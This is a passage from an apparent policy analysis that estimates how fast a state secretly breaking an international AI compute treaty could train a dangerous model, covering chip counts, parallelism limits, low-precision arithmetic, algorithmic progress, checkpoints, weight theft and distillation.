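Fear of discovery, by contrast, would push a violator toward a shorter run. If a hidden site had a constant 10 percent chance of discovery each month, the reference run would have about a 60 percent chance of finishing undetected. A one-year run would have a 28 percent chance, and a three-year run only 2 percent. But with a monthly risk of 1 percent, even the three-year run would finish undetected about 70 percent of the time. These risks are invented for illustration, but they suggest that how long a violator would be willing to train depends much more on how well it could hide than on the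 economics of chips.

A violator also has less freedom to choose its training time than the theory allows. Under the formula, the number of operations and the available chips determine how long it must train. It can finish sooner only with more computing power or a training method that needs fewer operations.

### The experiments before the final run

The training times given so far cover only the run that produces the finished model, but the experiments that come before it also take a lot of computing.

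Denain and Wu compared how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development went on the final runs of released models:

| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent |

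The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the operations in these companies' final runs, used the training-time formula to convert them into chip-hours, and priced each chip-hour at $1.50 to $3. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, which calculated the cost of GPT-4.5 directly from the size of its cluster, the length of its run and the price of a chip-hour. In both cases the researchers matched each period of spending with models released about three months later.

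The shares are rough. One MiniMax video model accounts for about 40 percent of the company's estimated spending on final runs, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that family of models, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent. OpenAI's total comes from figures it showed investors before the year ended, so it includes projections.

Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending rather than operations, and that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. This hardly affects estimates of time, because inefficient work still occupies the cluster. If a violator needed the same proportion of experiments as MiniMax and ran them all on the reference cluster, the whole project would take about 21 months. With OpenAI's proportion, it would take more than four years.

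Those totals are almost certainly too long for a covert project. The companies' budgets paid for many models and for research that might only be useful years later, but a violator needs only one model. It could do many of its experiments before it had the cluster. It could also copy methods that others had already tested, which is why Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

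Copying a rival's methods does not remove the need for a training run. Epoch AI argued in an April 2026 analysis that even a company that understood those methods instantly would need perhaps three months to train a new model with them. Epoch AI added that MiniMax and Z.ai, which can learn from the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

It is safer for a government to assume thorough preparation, as the IAEA does, and count none of the time spent on experiments as warning. But if a team with untested methods needed large trials that used as much cluster time as the reference run, the model would be ready after nearly ten months instead of five.

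## How the number of chips changes the length of a run

All of these durations assume a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips is in the denominator of the training-time formula, so a cluster ten times as large should finish the same run in a tenth of the time:

| H100-equivalents | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|
| 16 (MIRI's limit for an unregistered cluster) | About 2,500 years |
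| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 146 days |
| 1 million | 15 days |
| 20.2 million (roughly the world stock) | 17 hours |

*How to Catch a GPU* takes its figure for the world stock from an Epoch AI count of frontier AI chips, and the table treats each chip as one H100. The reference cluster would be about half a percent of that stock. A state would not need a large share of the world's chips to finish a run in months, though how many it could hide is a separate question.

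Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest commercial data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, held the record with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. That site would have needed six months for the reference run. By late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 and would have needed 19 days. If construction goes to plan, Meta's Hyperion will have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, enough to finish in four days. The one Chinese site on Epoch AI's list, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had about 130,000 in January 2026 and would have needed nearly four months.

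A cluster can also grow or shrink during a run. If a violator doubled the reference cluster at the halfway point, the run would take 110 days rather than 146. If other governments instead found and seized half the reference cluster's chips at that point, and the violator continued from the last checkpoint with the rest, the run would take 219 days.

Simple division gives misleading answers for very small clusters because the model has to fit in their memory. Chinchilla scaling, a common recipe, calls for about 20 tokens of training data per weight. At that ratio, the reference run would produce a model with about 2 trillion weights, trained on 41 trillion tokens. At two bytes each, the weights alone would take up about 4,000 gigabytes, but 16 H100s have only 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A cluster of 10,000 H100s has plenty of memory, but a four-year run would use up most of the chips' working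 life. Scher and colleagues put the usual life cycle of an AI chip at only a few years.

### Why a run can't be divided indefinitely

Very large clusters run into a different problem, which is that training steps must happen one after another. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, work out how each weight should change and update the weights. The next step starts from the updated weights, so even a million chips can only share the work of one step at a time.

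Engineers divide the work of training among chips in several ways, usually at the same time. They can give each chip a different part of the batch, and the chips then combine their results before each update. They can put different layers of the model on different chips, which pass the data from one to the next as on an assembly line. They can also split the calculations inside a layer, but then the chips must exchange results after every one or two calculations, which requires very fast links. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers split the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the calculations within layers 8 ways, using 4,096 chips in total.

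As engineers add chips, each chip does less arithmetic per step, but the time it spends moving data does not fall as fast. Eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for data.

Larger batches shorten a run by letting more chips work in parallel and reducing the number of steps, but only up to a point. Each batch provides an estimate of how the weights should change, and a small batch gives a noisy one. Once a batch is large enough to give a fairly accurate estimate, adding more data leads to almost the same update. Researchers call this point the critical batch size. Beyond it, more data per step saves few steps, so most of the extra computation is wasted. A state with chips to spare might accept the waste to save a little time.

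The number of steps and the time per step set a floor under the length of a run:

*shortest training time = (tokens of training data / tokens per batch) × shortest time per step*

GPT-3 and Falcon-180B were trained with batches of about 4 million tokens. With batches of that size, the reference run's 41 trillion tokens would take about 10 million steps. Each step would take 1.2 seconds on the reference cluster and 0.12 seconds on a million chips.

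Epoch AI estimates the shortest possible training step for a 120-layer model trained on chips that need at least 9 microseconds to exchange results. Each step requires two exchanges per layer on the way forward through the model and two on the way back, for a total of 480 exchanges that take at least 4.3 milliseconds. Ten million such steps take about 12 hours. At 40 percent utilisation, a violator would need about 29 million H100-equivalents to train that fast, which is more than the world has.

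The floor is higher for a smaller model trained on more data. Reflection AI trained its Beam model on about 1,000 tokens per weight in use, compared with 20 in the reference run. With that ratio and the same number of layers, the reference run would need seven times as many steps, and the floor would rise to three and a half days. That is still well below the 15 days the run would take on a million chips.

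Chips start to lose efficiency long before a run reaches this floor. In 2024 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that a three-month run could use its chips efficiently up to about 2 × 10^28 operations, 40 times the size of the reference run. Beyond that, moving data would take longer than arithmetic. At about 2 × 10^31 operations, even unlimited chips could not finish the run in three months, because the steps could not get any shorter. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* describes this second threshold as a kind of speed limit.

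Those figures apply to enormous models trained for three months, but they give some idea of how many chips the reference run could use before it had the same problem. A run at the efficiency limit would take roughly 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per step, depending on how much developers increase the batch as models grow. The reference run would reach a similar pace with between several hundred thousand and a million chips. This comparison is rough, and a larger batch would change the number of chips considerably.

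A study by Zhang and colleagues, published days before Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's, found that the critical batch size grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the amount of training data. If their formula holds at this scale, the reference run could use batches of about 44 million tokens and would need fewer than a million steps, which would lower the floor to about an hour. Epoch AI calculates that this faster growth in batch size would raise the efficiency limit for a three-month run from 2 × 10^28 operations to about 3 × 10^30. Other training methods might raise it further.

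Better hardware has helped less. Communication delay improved more slowly between 2017 and 2024 than any other relevant measure of chip performance. The H100 has a lower efficiency limit than the older A100 because its links and memory improved less than its arithmetic speed. A count of H100-equivalents can therefore overstate what a cluster can do in a single run, especially if the violator had to use poor networking equipment.

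Reinforcement learning also has a minimum duration, because a model has to finish its attempts at a task before anyone can score them, and extra chips produce more attempts without making each one much faster. If each round of attempts took an hour, for example, and the model needed 1,000 rounds in strict sequence, the rounds would take about six weeks on a cluster of any size. Developers can overlap the rounds to some extent, so the actual minimum would be shorter. But a violator that wanted an agent capable of long tasks could not count on finishing in the 15 days that a million chips would need for the reference run.

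For clusters of between 10,000 and a few hundred thousand chips, simple division is accurate enough, so governments should assume that a violator with twice as many hidden chips would finish in about half the time. Above a million chips, the limits to parallel training add little warning, because the run is already short. Going from 100,000 chips to a million saves 131 days, and going from one million to ten million could save at most another 13.

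Training time also affects how often inspectors need to count declared chips. Under MIRI's draft, governments would update their chip registers every 90 days. A state that diverted about 160,000 H100-equivalents just after one update, and had a site ready for them, could finish the reference run before the next update was due. The draft has other safeguards that might reveal the diversion sooner, including continuous monitoring of declared sites and 14 days' notice before anyone moves chips.

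### What the proposed limits imply

The same arithmetic works in reverse. If a treaty limits both the size of a training run and the speed of a computer, dividing one by the other gives the time that a computer at the speed limit would need to reach the forbidden size. Full utilisation gives the shortest possible time, so it is the cautious assumption:

| Proposal | Size of run | Speed | Time at full utilisation |
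|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft, ban | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, licensing | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre, ban | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 116 days |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 116 days |

At 40 percent utilisation, all of these times would be two and a half times as long. One of the two speed bans is set at 10^19 operations per second, the top speed of about 10,000 H100s, and the other at 10^20, the top speed of about 100,000. The reference run would be too small to fall under either ban on runs of 10^27 operations, but large enough to need a licence or a report.

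These times are only partly the result of designers choosing a warning period. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, applies the limit of 10^20 operations per second to running a finished model, not to the cluster that trains it, because he wants to keep AI from working too fast for people to control. He set the training limit at 10^27 operations because that was more than anyone had used at the time, and he expected governments to adjust it as they learned more. The 116 days it would take to reach the training limit at 10^20 operations per second therefore look like a by-product of two limits set for other reasons.

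His reporting thresholds for run size and cluster speed are closer to a deliberate match. Aguirre notes that a cluster at 10^18 operations per second, about 1,000 H100s, would take several months to complete a run of 10^25 operations. He would also require any fast-linked cluster of that speed to get regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. This rule matters more for a covert project than the ban on fast models does, because a cluster just too slow to need permission would take 32 years to perform 10^27 operations at full utilisation.

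*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. Like Aguirre's plan, it sets the threshold for the size of a run at the same multiple of the speed threshold for both the ban and the licence. This suggests that they set the numbers together, though not necessarily with the length of a run in mind. Even if they did consider length, a lone cluster at the banned speed would reach the banned size in only about a sixth of the 20 years.

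MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations, and notes that a run of that length would be unprecedented and might be detected. But it lists this as a secondary consideration, to which MIRI gave little priority. MIRI chose a low limit mainly because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, and existing models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities.

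Scher and colleagues wanted the limit on clusters to make an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware "infeasibly slow". MIRI picked the forbidden size out of caution about capabilities, then checked that a small cluster would take a long time to reach it. The reference run would take 2,500 years on 16 chips, but MIRI set the limit that low to guard against a dangerous model that might need far less computation.

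The two years also depend on the violator using one cluster at the limit. A state willing to break the training ban would be unlikely to respect the cluster rule, and with 1,000 hidden H100s it would reach 10^24 operations in under two weeks. The cluster rule is useful mainly because it gives inspectors a reason to act as soon as they find a larger unregistered cluster, without having to prove what it was computing.

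### Many small sites instead of one

A violator could not make many 16-chip clusters work together as well as a single machine, because ordinary internet connections are much slower than the links inside a data centre. MIRI relied on this difference when it wrote the rule. Without it, a hundred clusters would reach 10^24 operations in about a week, and the calculation for 16 chips would be irrelevant.

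MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that the draft did not deal with this threat well enough. The draft's definition of a cluster already made such training illegal, but the ban is of little use if inspectors can't enforce it. A MIRI researcher reviewed published experiments and built a simulator to estimate how well training would work across many small sites. Based on the results, MIRI concluded that a violator could feasibly train this way.

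In response, MIRI added a limit on memory. A set of chips would need registration if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it was below the limit on speed. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many sites.

These estimates, which MIRI published in a summary ahead of the full report, are uncertain because the simulator extrapolates from experiments to scales that nobody has tried. They could be wrong in either direction, since methods for training over slow connections might improve, or might work less well at a large scale than the experiments suggest.

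The memory limit also works mostly by making the project more expensive and risky, rather than by slowing training once the sites are running. MIRI expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks it highly unlikely that a violator could keep all of them secret. If that is right, the extra warning would come largely from the long period of buying and installing equipment. A government estimating how long the training itself would take should add up all the chips that could work together and allow for the slower connections, because the size of the largest single site is a poor guide to training time.

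### Whether to keep the chips

Under MIRI's draft treaty, most of the world's chips would stay in declared data centres, under inspection, and go on running existing models. If a government then withdrew from the treaty and expelled the inspectors, it would have a working cluster from the first day. A site with a million H100-equivalents could finish the reference run in about two weeks.

Scher and colleagues accepted this risk to preserve the benefits of existing AI, although they think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world had dismantled its chips and chip industry. The choice is therefore between a treaty that a government could break within weeks and one that would end most of the world's present use of AI.

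MIRI's draft treaty includes several measures between these extremes. Its governing council could cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth, so that no country builds up a surplus for a quick breakout. The rules on factory equipment would be stricter than those on chips, because a stock of chips wears out in a few years, but a country that joined the treaty, built a chip industry and then withdrew could supply itself for much longer.

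The draft would also let inspectors restrict the speed of chips and the links between them, so that a declared site could run models but not easily train them. Chips training a model together must exchange results quickly, so a million chips with slow links would train far more slowly than a million-chip training cluster. If the restrictions were built into the hardware, a government that seized the site would have to undo them or rewire the site before it could start a large run. The delay would depend on how thoroughly engineers had built in the restrictions, and Scher and colleagues expect the most secure controls on chips to take years to develop.

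One of the designers of Plan A, a proposal for joint American and Chinese licensing of chip sales, calls a growing stock of chips "dry tinder". The chips do no harm while the agreement holds. If it fails, developers can use all of them at once, and AI may advance faster than it would have with a smaller stock. A pause that let the stock keep growing could even leave the world in more danger than no pause would.

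The group behind the plan, the AI Futures Project, still defends building more chips. Its plan would let AI improve gradually under supervision, and the group prefers that the improvement come from computing power rather than better algorithms, because algorithms can leak to a covert project, while inspectors can watch and guard a data centre. Spare computing power would also let developers choose safer but less efficient training methods. For example, they might keep a model reasoning in readable text even if a less transparent method would get the same results with fewer operations.

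To deal with the tinder, the group proposes to put new data centres where their owners could not defend them. The United States would build its own in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build in Canada, next to the United States. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own data centres before the other could seize them. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves, agreed in advance, that roughly preserved the earlier balance of power. The group considered sites further from the rival country, but feared that the two countries might fight over them, that an owner might manage to defend them, or that neither would bother to destroy them.

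If a million chips can complete a dangerous run in two weeks, the owner must destroy them within days of the deal breaking down. It might hesitate, especially if it blamed the other side or hoped to rescue the deal. It would also have to destroy any checkpoints and leave no large number of chips to salvage. The plan would lose its main protection if the two countries built the same capacity at home, where nearly all of their largest sites are now.

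Another of Plan A's designers estimates a 50 percent chance that such an agreement would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If this personal judgement is even roughly right, governments can't treat collapse as a remote possibility when they decide how many chips to allow. An agreement based on MIRI's draft could also collapse, though its limits on production should keep the stock of chips smaller. Dismantling the chips would give the most protection against collapse, but it would be the hardest option to agree on and would give any state that kept a secret reserve a greater advantage over the others.

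As the total stock of chips grows, hidden chips also become harder to rule out. The length of a covert run depends on the absolute number of chips that inspectors miss, not on their share of the total. To rule out a 146-day run on 100,000 hidden chips, inspectors must account for about 99.5 percent of today's 20.2 million. If the stock grew tenfold, they would have to account for 99.95 percent.

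## Reaching the same capability with less computation

A violator that can't hide more chips can still finish sooner if training takes fewer operations. Researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the reference run takes 146 days with today's methods, 49 days with next year's and 16 days with those of the year after. The violator could also keep the run at 146 days and use fewer chips. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

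The factor of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted the same standard texts. They fitted a formula in which each year of progress has the same effect as a larger model and more data. The computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The study covered only pretraining.

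Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models by estimated overall capability and estimates a factor of 6 a year, or about 9 among models with the best methods of their time. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, guesses 10 including post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation.

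| Estimate | Yearly factor | Reference run after one year | H100-equivalents needed for a 146-day run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 | 49 days | 11,000 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 24 days | 2,800 |
| Ho's guess in 2026 | 10 | 15 days | 1,000 |
| MIRI | 60 | 2.4 days | 28 |

If MIRI's figure applied, two years of progress would make the reference run almost feasible on the 16 chips that the draft treaty leaves unregistered. But the figure measures how quickly developers match a capability level that some model has already reached, which they can do partly by training on the stronger model's output. Ho points out that this shortcut doesn't produce capabilities beyond the stronger model's. A violator that wanted capabilities no existing model has should expect slower progress.

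These estimates are all uncertain. The pretraining estimates that Ho collected range, with their error bars, from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. There are few data points to fit, because companies often keep their training computation secret and models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Ho finds the high figures hard to reconcile with the models, because a factor of 10 a year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and isn't that different in design.

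### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual inventions behind this progress, which Ho and colleagues had estimated at a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the features they tested reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10. The inventions they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10, according to published estimates.

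Most of the missing progress seems to come from inventions that save more computation as runs get larger. The main one is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla recipe for balancing model size and data together account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. That share is very uncertain, because their largest models had only 29 million weights and they had to extrapolate to runs many thousands of times larger.

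If they are right, some of the yearly factor of 3 came from companies building bigger clusters, which let them get more out of a few old ideas. A treaty that froze the size of training runs would then also slow algorithmic progress, even if it did not restrict research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that researchers may have favoured methods that work well at large scale because they kept getting more chips. With a fixed number of chips, they might learn to make better use of small runs.

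For a violator with 100,000 chips, the question matters mainly for future progress, because the reference run is large enough to benefit fully from existing methods. The finding is more reassuring about hidden clusters of a few dozen chips, where measured gains have been far smaller.

### Faster arithmetic on the same chips

Engineers can also speed up each operation by using shorter numbers. The reference run uses 16-bit numbers, but a violator could train with 8-bit numbers or, on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, 4-bit ones. Training still takes the same number of operations, so this gain adds to algorithmic progress, and a limit on total FLOP would not prevent it.

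In tests, lower-precision numbers have sped up training much less than they raise a chip's top speed. NVIDIA rates its Blackwell Ultra chip three times as fast at 4-bit as at 8-bit arithmetic. But NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that 8-bit training was at most 1.33 times as fast as 16-bit training, and 4-bit training was 1.59 times as fast. *Quartet II* (2026) reports speedups of 1.48 to 1.68 times for 4-bit training, with the largest gain on the largest model. With the speedups NVIDIA measured, the reference run would take 110 days with 8-bit numbers and 92 days with 4-bit numbers. H100s have no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so a violator with older chips could go no lower than 8-bit.

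Better software also shortens training. In the three months to June 2026, NVIDIA made its chips about 1.3 times as fast at training DeepSeek-V3 without changing the hardware. NVIDIA distributes the improved software to developers, so a covert team could probably get it.

Shorter numbers cause rounding errors, which raise the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a 4-bit run on 10 trillion tokens ended with a loss slightly more than 1.5 percent above that of an 8-bit run. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger model trained in 4-bit on 20 trillion tokens, and estimates a gap of less than 0.4 percent compared with 16-bit training. By the usual rule of thumb, that run took about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, so 4-bit training already works at more than six times the limit in MIRI's draft.

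Training with 4-bit numbers does not work for every part of a model. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, found that training broke down after 300 billion tokens when they used 4-bit numbers in every layer of a model with 8 billion weights. They had to keep the last 15 percent of the layers in 16-bit. They also found that the best recipes often looked worse than others until well past 150 billion tokens, so a team developing its own recipe would need long and expensive trials. A covert team could avoid most of these trials by copying NVIDIA's public recipe.

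### Stopping a run early

A model improves throughout training, so a dangerous checkpoint may exist long before the planned end of a run. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, give some idea of what a violator would lose by stopping early. Ho and colleagues started from the one in the Chinchilla study:

*loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The Chinchilla researchers published these constants in 2022: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With 2 trillion weights and 41 trillion tokens, the reference run would finish with a loss of about 1.780. The run would have processed half the data after 73 days, and the formula gives a loss of 1.794 for that amount and 1.810 for a quarter of the data. Halving the computation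 would therefore raise the loss by less than 1 percent.

The formula describes completed runs. A checkpoint from the middle of a run would do somewhat worse, because developers usually gradually shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end, which lowers the loss further. A violator in a hurry could start this stage early, or imitate its effect by averaging several recent checkpoints, as NVIDIA did to judge Nemotron's progress during training.

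At this scale, even tiny differences in loss take a lot of computation to make up. If 4-bit arithmetic raised the loss of the reference run by 0.4 percent, the finished model would match a 16-bit run stopped after about 100 days. Since the 4-bit run takes 92 days, it would save just over a week. The true saving is probably larger, because NVIDIA found that switching to 16-bit numbers removes much of the added loss. In NVIDIA's tests of smaller models, those trained in 4-bit also did about as well on benchmarks as the 16-bit ones, despite their slightly higher loss.

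That result also illustrates why loss is a poor guide to when a particular capability will appear. Loss averages the model's errors over all kinds of text, very little of which relates to, say, breaking into computers, so a model could acquire a dangerous skill while its loss hardly changed. The choice of data can matter more than the amount. In one of NVIDIA's experiments, adding specially generated questions and answers to a 100-billion-token stage of further training raised a model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9. Some of that gain may reflect practice at answering exam questions. But the reference cluster would process 100 billion tokens in about nine hours, so a model could change a good deal from one day to the next.

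Nobody can tell from the scaling law whether the violator would have the capability it wanted on day 73 or day 146. A cautious government would plan for the earlier date, or an even earlier one if it thought existing models were already close to being dangerous.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for restricting research into better methods, in addition to restricting chips and training runs. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of 3 a year, the largest cluster that inspectors could safely ignore would have to shrink just as fast. Eventually even consumer computers would be dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that control through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

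Steady progress would at least give inspectors time to adjust, but a sudden jump would not. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. Another improvement of that size would shorten the reference run to 20 days. They also worry that someone might find an alternative to deep learning, the training of large neural networks behind all current leading models. If the alternative needed far fewer chips, a treaty built on counting chips would fail.

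Enforcing the research restrictions relies on there being few people who can do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, set up programmes for whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that legal training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, and that this ban might have to be quite broad within AI. Governments could also abuse the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which they consider a much greater danger to freedom.

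A more practical objection is that a state that can hide 100,000 chips could surely hide a research team, especially since much of the work needs only a few chips. The ban would do more to stop the open research that a covert team could otherwise read. That may be enough to make it worthwhile, because a covert team would struggle to match the historical pace alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that staff at the leading AI companies have more than doubled each year since late 2022. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, though this figure mainly concerns the cost of running models, not training them. A covert team of a few hundred people might need many years to double the whole field's cumulative effort.

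### How much a covert team could learn from others

Plan A would let research continue, so a covert team could learn from it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares several policies for dealing with this risk. Developers could publish all their training code and methods, show them only to selected outsiders who release filtered information, or guard them as closely as possible. Governments could also ban research that needs a lot of computing power, which would leave little new to leak. The group favours publication because outside experts and the public could then check whether new models were safe.

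One of Plan A's designers estimated how much of the licensed developers' progress would reach covert projects under the three policies that allow research. He assumed that half the progress would come from methods and data and half from larger training runs. A covert team could benefit from the larger runs only by stealing the weights. The last column below applies his figures for methods and data to the reference run, assuming licensed developers improve their methods by a factor of 3 in a year.

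| Policy | Methods and data that leak | Weights that leak | Total progress that leaks | Reference run after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 67 percent | 10 percent | 38 percent | 70 days |
| Filtered information | 47 percent | 1 percent | 24 percent | 87 days |
| Close secrecy | 14 percent | 0.1 percent | 7 percent | 125 days |

Compared with close secrecy, publication would reduce other governments' warning by 55 days in the first year. The leak rates behind this estimate are one person's guesses, and the loss should be smaller if Plan A works as intended, since licensed developers would then improve their models mainly by adding computing power. On the other hand, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of today's efficiency gains belongs to individual developers, so methods may now spread more slowly than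 people often assume, and full publication would remove that obstacle to their spread.

### Help from AI researchers

AI systems could make up for a small staff by doing some of the research. They already do a lot of the programming at leading companies, but the evidence that this speeds up AI progress is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. At the end of November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, had said a major factor in recent gains was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors.

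Both statements could be true if AI help has mostly offset the growing difficulty of research. The October assessment drew on an internal index of capability, so it is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but new models may also have changed the situation within a few weeks. As a sign of faster work at OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists that contributors to the company's Codex programming tool completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. But more code doesn't necessarily mean better training methods.

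Tadepalli modelled AI taking over more and more research while the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI learned new research tasks quickly enough and the computation needed to run it fell quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, but he warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as a probability. His model also leaves out any shortage of chips for experiments and training, which would affect a covert project more than any other.

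On a hidden cluster, AI systems doing research would compete with the training run for chips. Suppose the violator used the entire reference cluster for AI-led research until training needed only a third as much computation. Training would then take 49 days instead of 146, so the project would finish sooner only if the research took less than 97 days. Ho and colleagues estimate that the whole field has needed about a year for a gain of that size. To finish sooner, the violator's AI systems would have to make progress almost four times as fast as the field did.

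The violator might not need its own cluster to develop training methods that use less computation. MIRI's draft would let existing models keep running in declared data centres, and inspectors might struggle to tell a covert team's research questions from ordinary use. If the team used those models for its research, it could have the improved methods ready before anyone switched on the hidden chips.

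## Starting from a model that already exists

All of these estimates assume that the violator trains its model from scratch. If it already has the weights of a finished model, it can skip most of the work, because somebody else has paid for the pretraining. It only has to train whatever the model still lacks. If f is the fraction of the total computation that remains, then

*training time = f × total FLOP / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)*

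The reference run takes 73 days to finish if half the computation is left, 15 days if 10 percent is left, and about 35 hours if 1 percent is left.

The remaining work may go more slowly than this, because much of it is likely to be reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. At 10 percent utilisation instead of 40, the last tenth of the reference run would take 58 days.

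A checkpoint also saves little if it comes from a much smaller run. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24 operations, 1 percent of the reference run. By a simple count of operations, a violator that started from this model would still have 99 percent of the work to do. The 15-day figure applies only to a violator that already has something close to the model it wants.

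### Where the weights could come from

Openly released weights are the easiest to get, because anyone can download them. A state could do so years before it decided to cheat. It would have a finished model, usually including the developer's post-training, but often not the training data, the code or the reinforcement learning tasks. It would also start some months behind the best models. Developers sometimes weaken a model before releasing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot measured its new model's ability to write exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, and deliberately reduced that ability before publishing the weights. A violator could try to train it back in, though it is unclear how much work that would take.

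A developer that trained a frontier model before an agreement, and kept it, has a much better starting point. It has the data, code and staff as well as the weights, and perhaps a stronger model that it never released. Since MIRI's draft would leave existing models in legal use, a government that wanted to cheat would not need to hide the weights and could copy them to a hidden cluster. It would lack only the computation for the next step. Few countries besides the United States and China are in this position.

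Theft could give other states the same weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights takes up 6,000 gigabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The thieves would probably get less of the data and know-how, so they might need time to learn how to train the model further. If the developer noticed the theft, other governments would have a warning before the violator turned on any chips.

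A violator can distill a stronger model without having its weights, by asking it a large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. The violator must already have a decent model and needs access to the stronger one for long enough to collect the answers. According to an estimate in the September proposal for a pause based on breakout time, distillation can quickly and cheaply bring a competitor to within one or two model generations of the frontier. The stronger model's owner can look for suspicious patterns of questions and close the accounts behind them, but it can't cut off access to weights that someone else already has.

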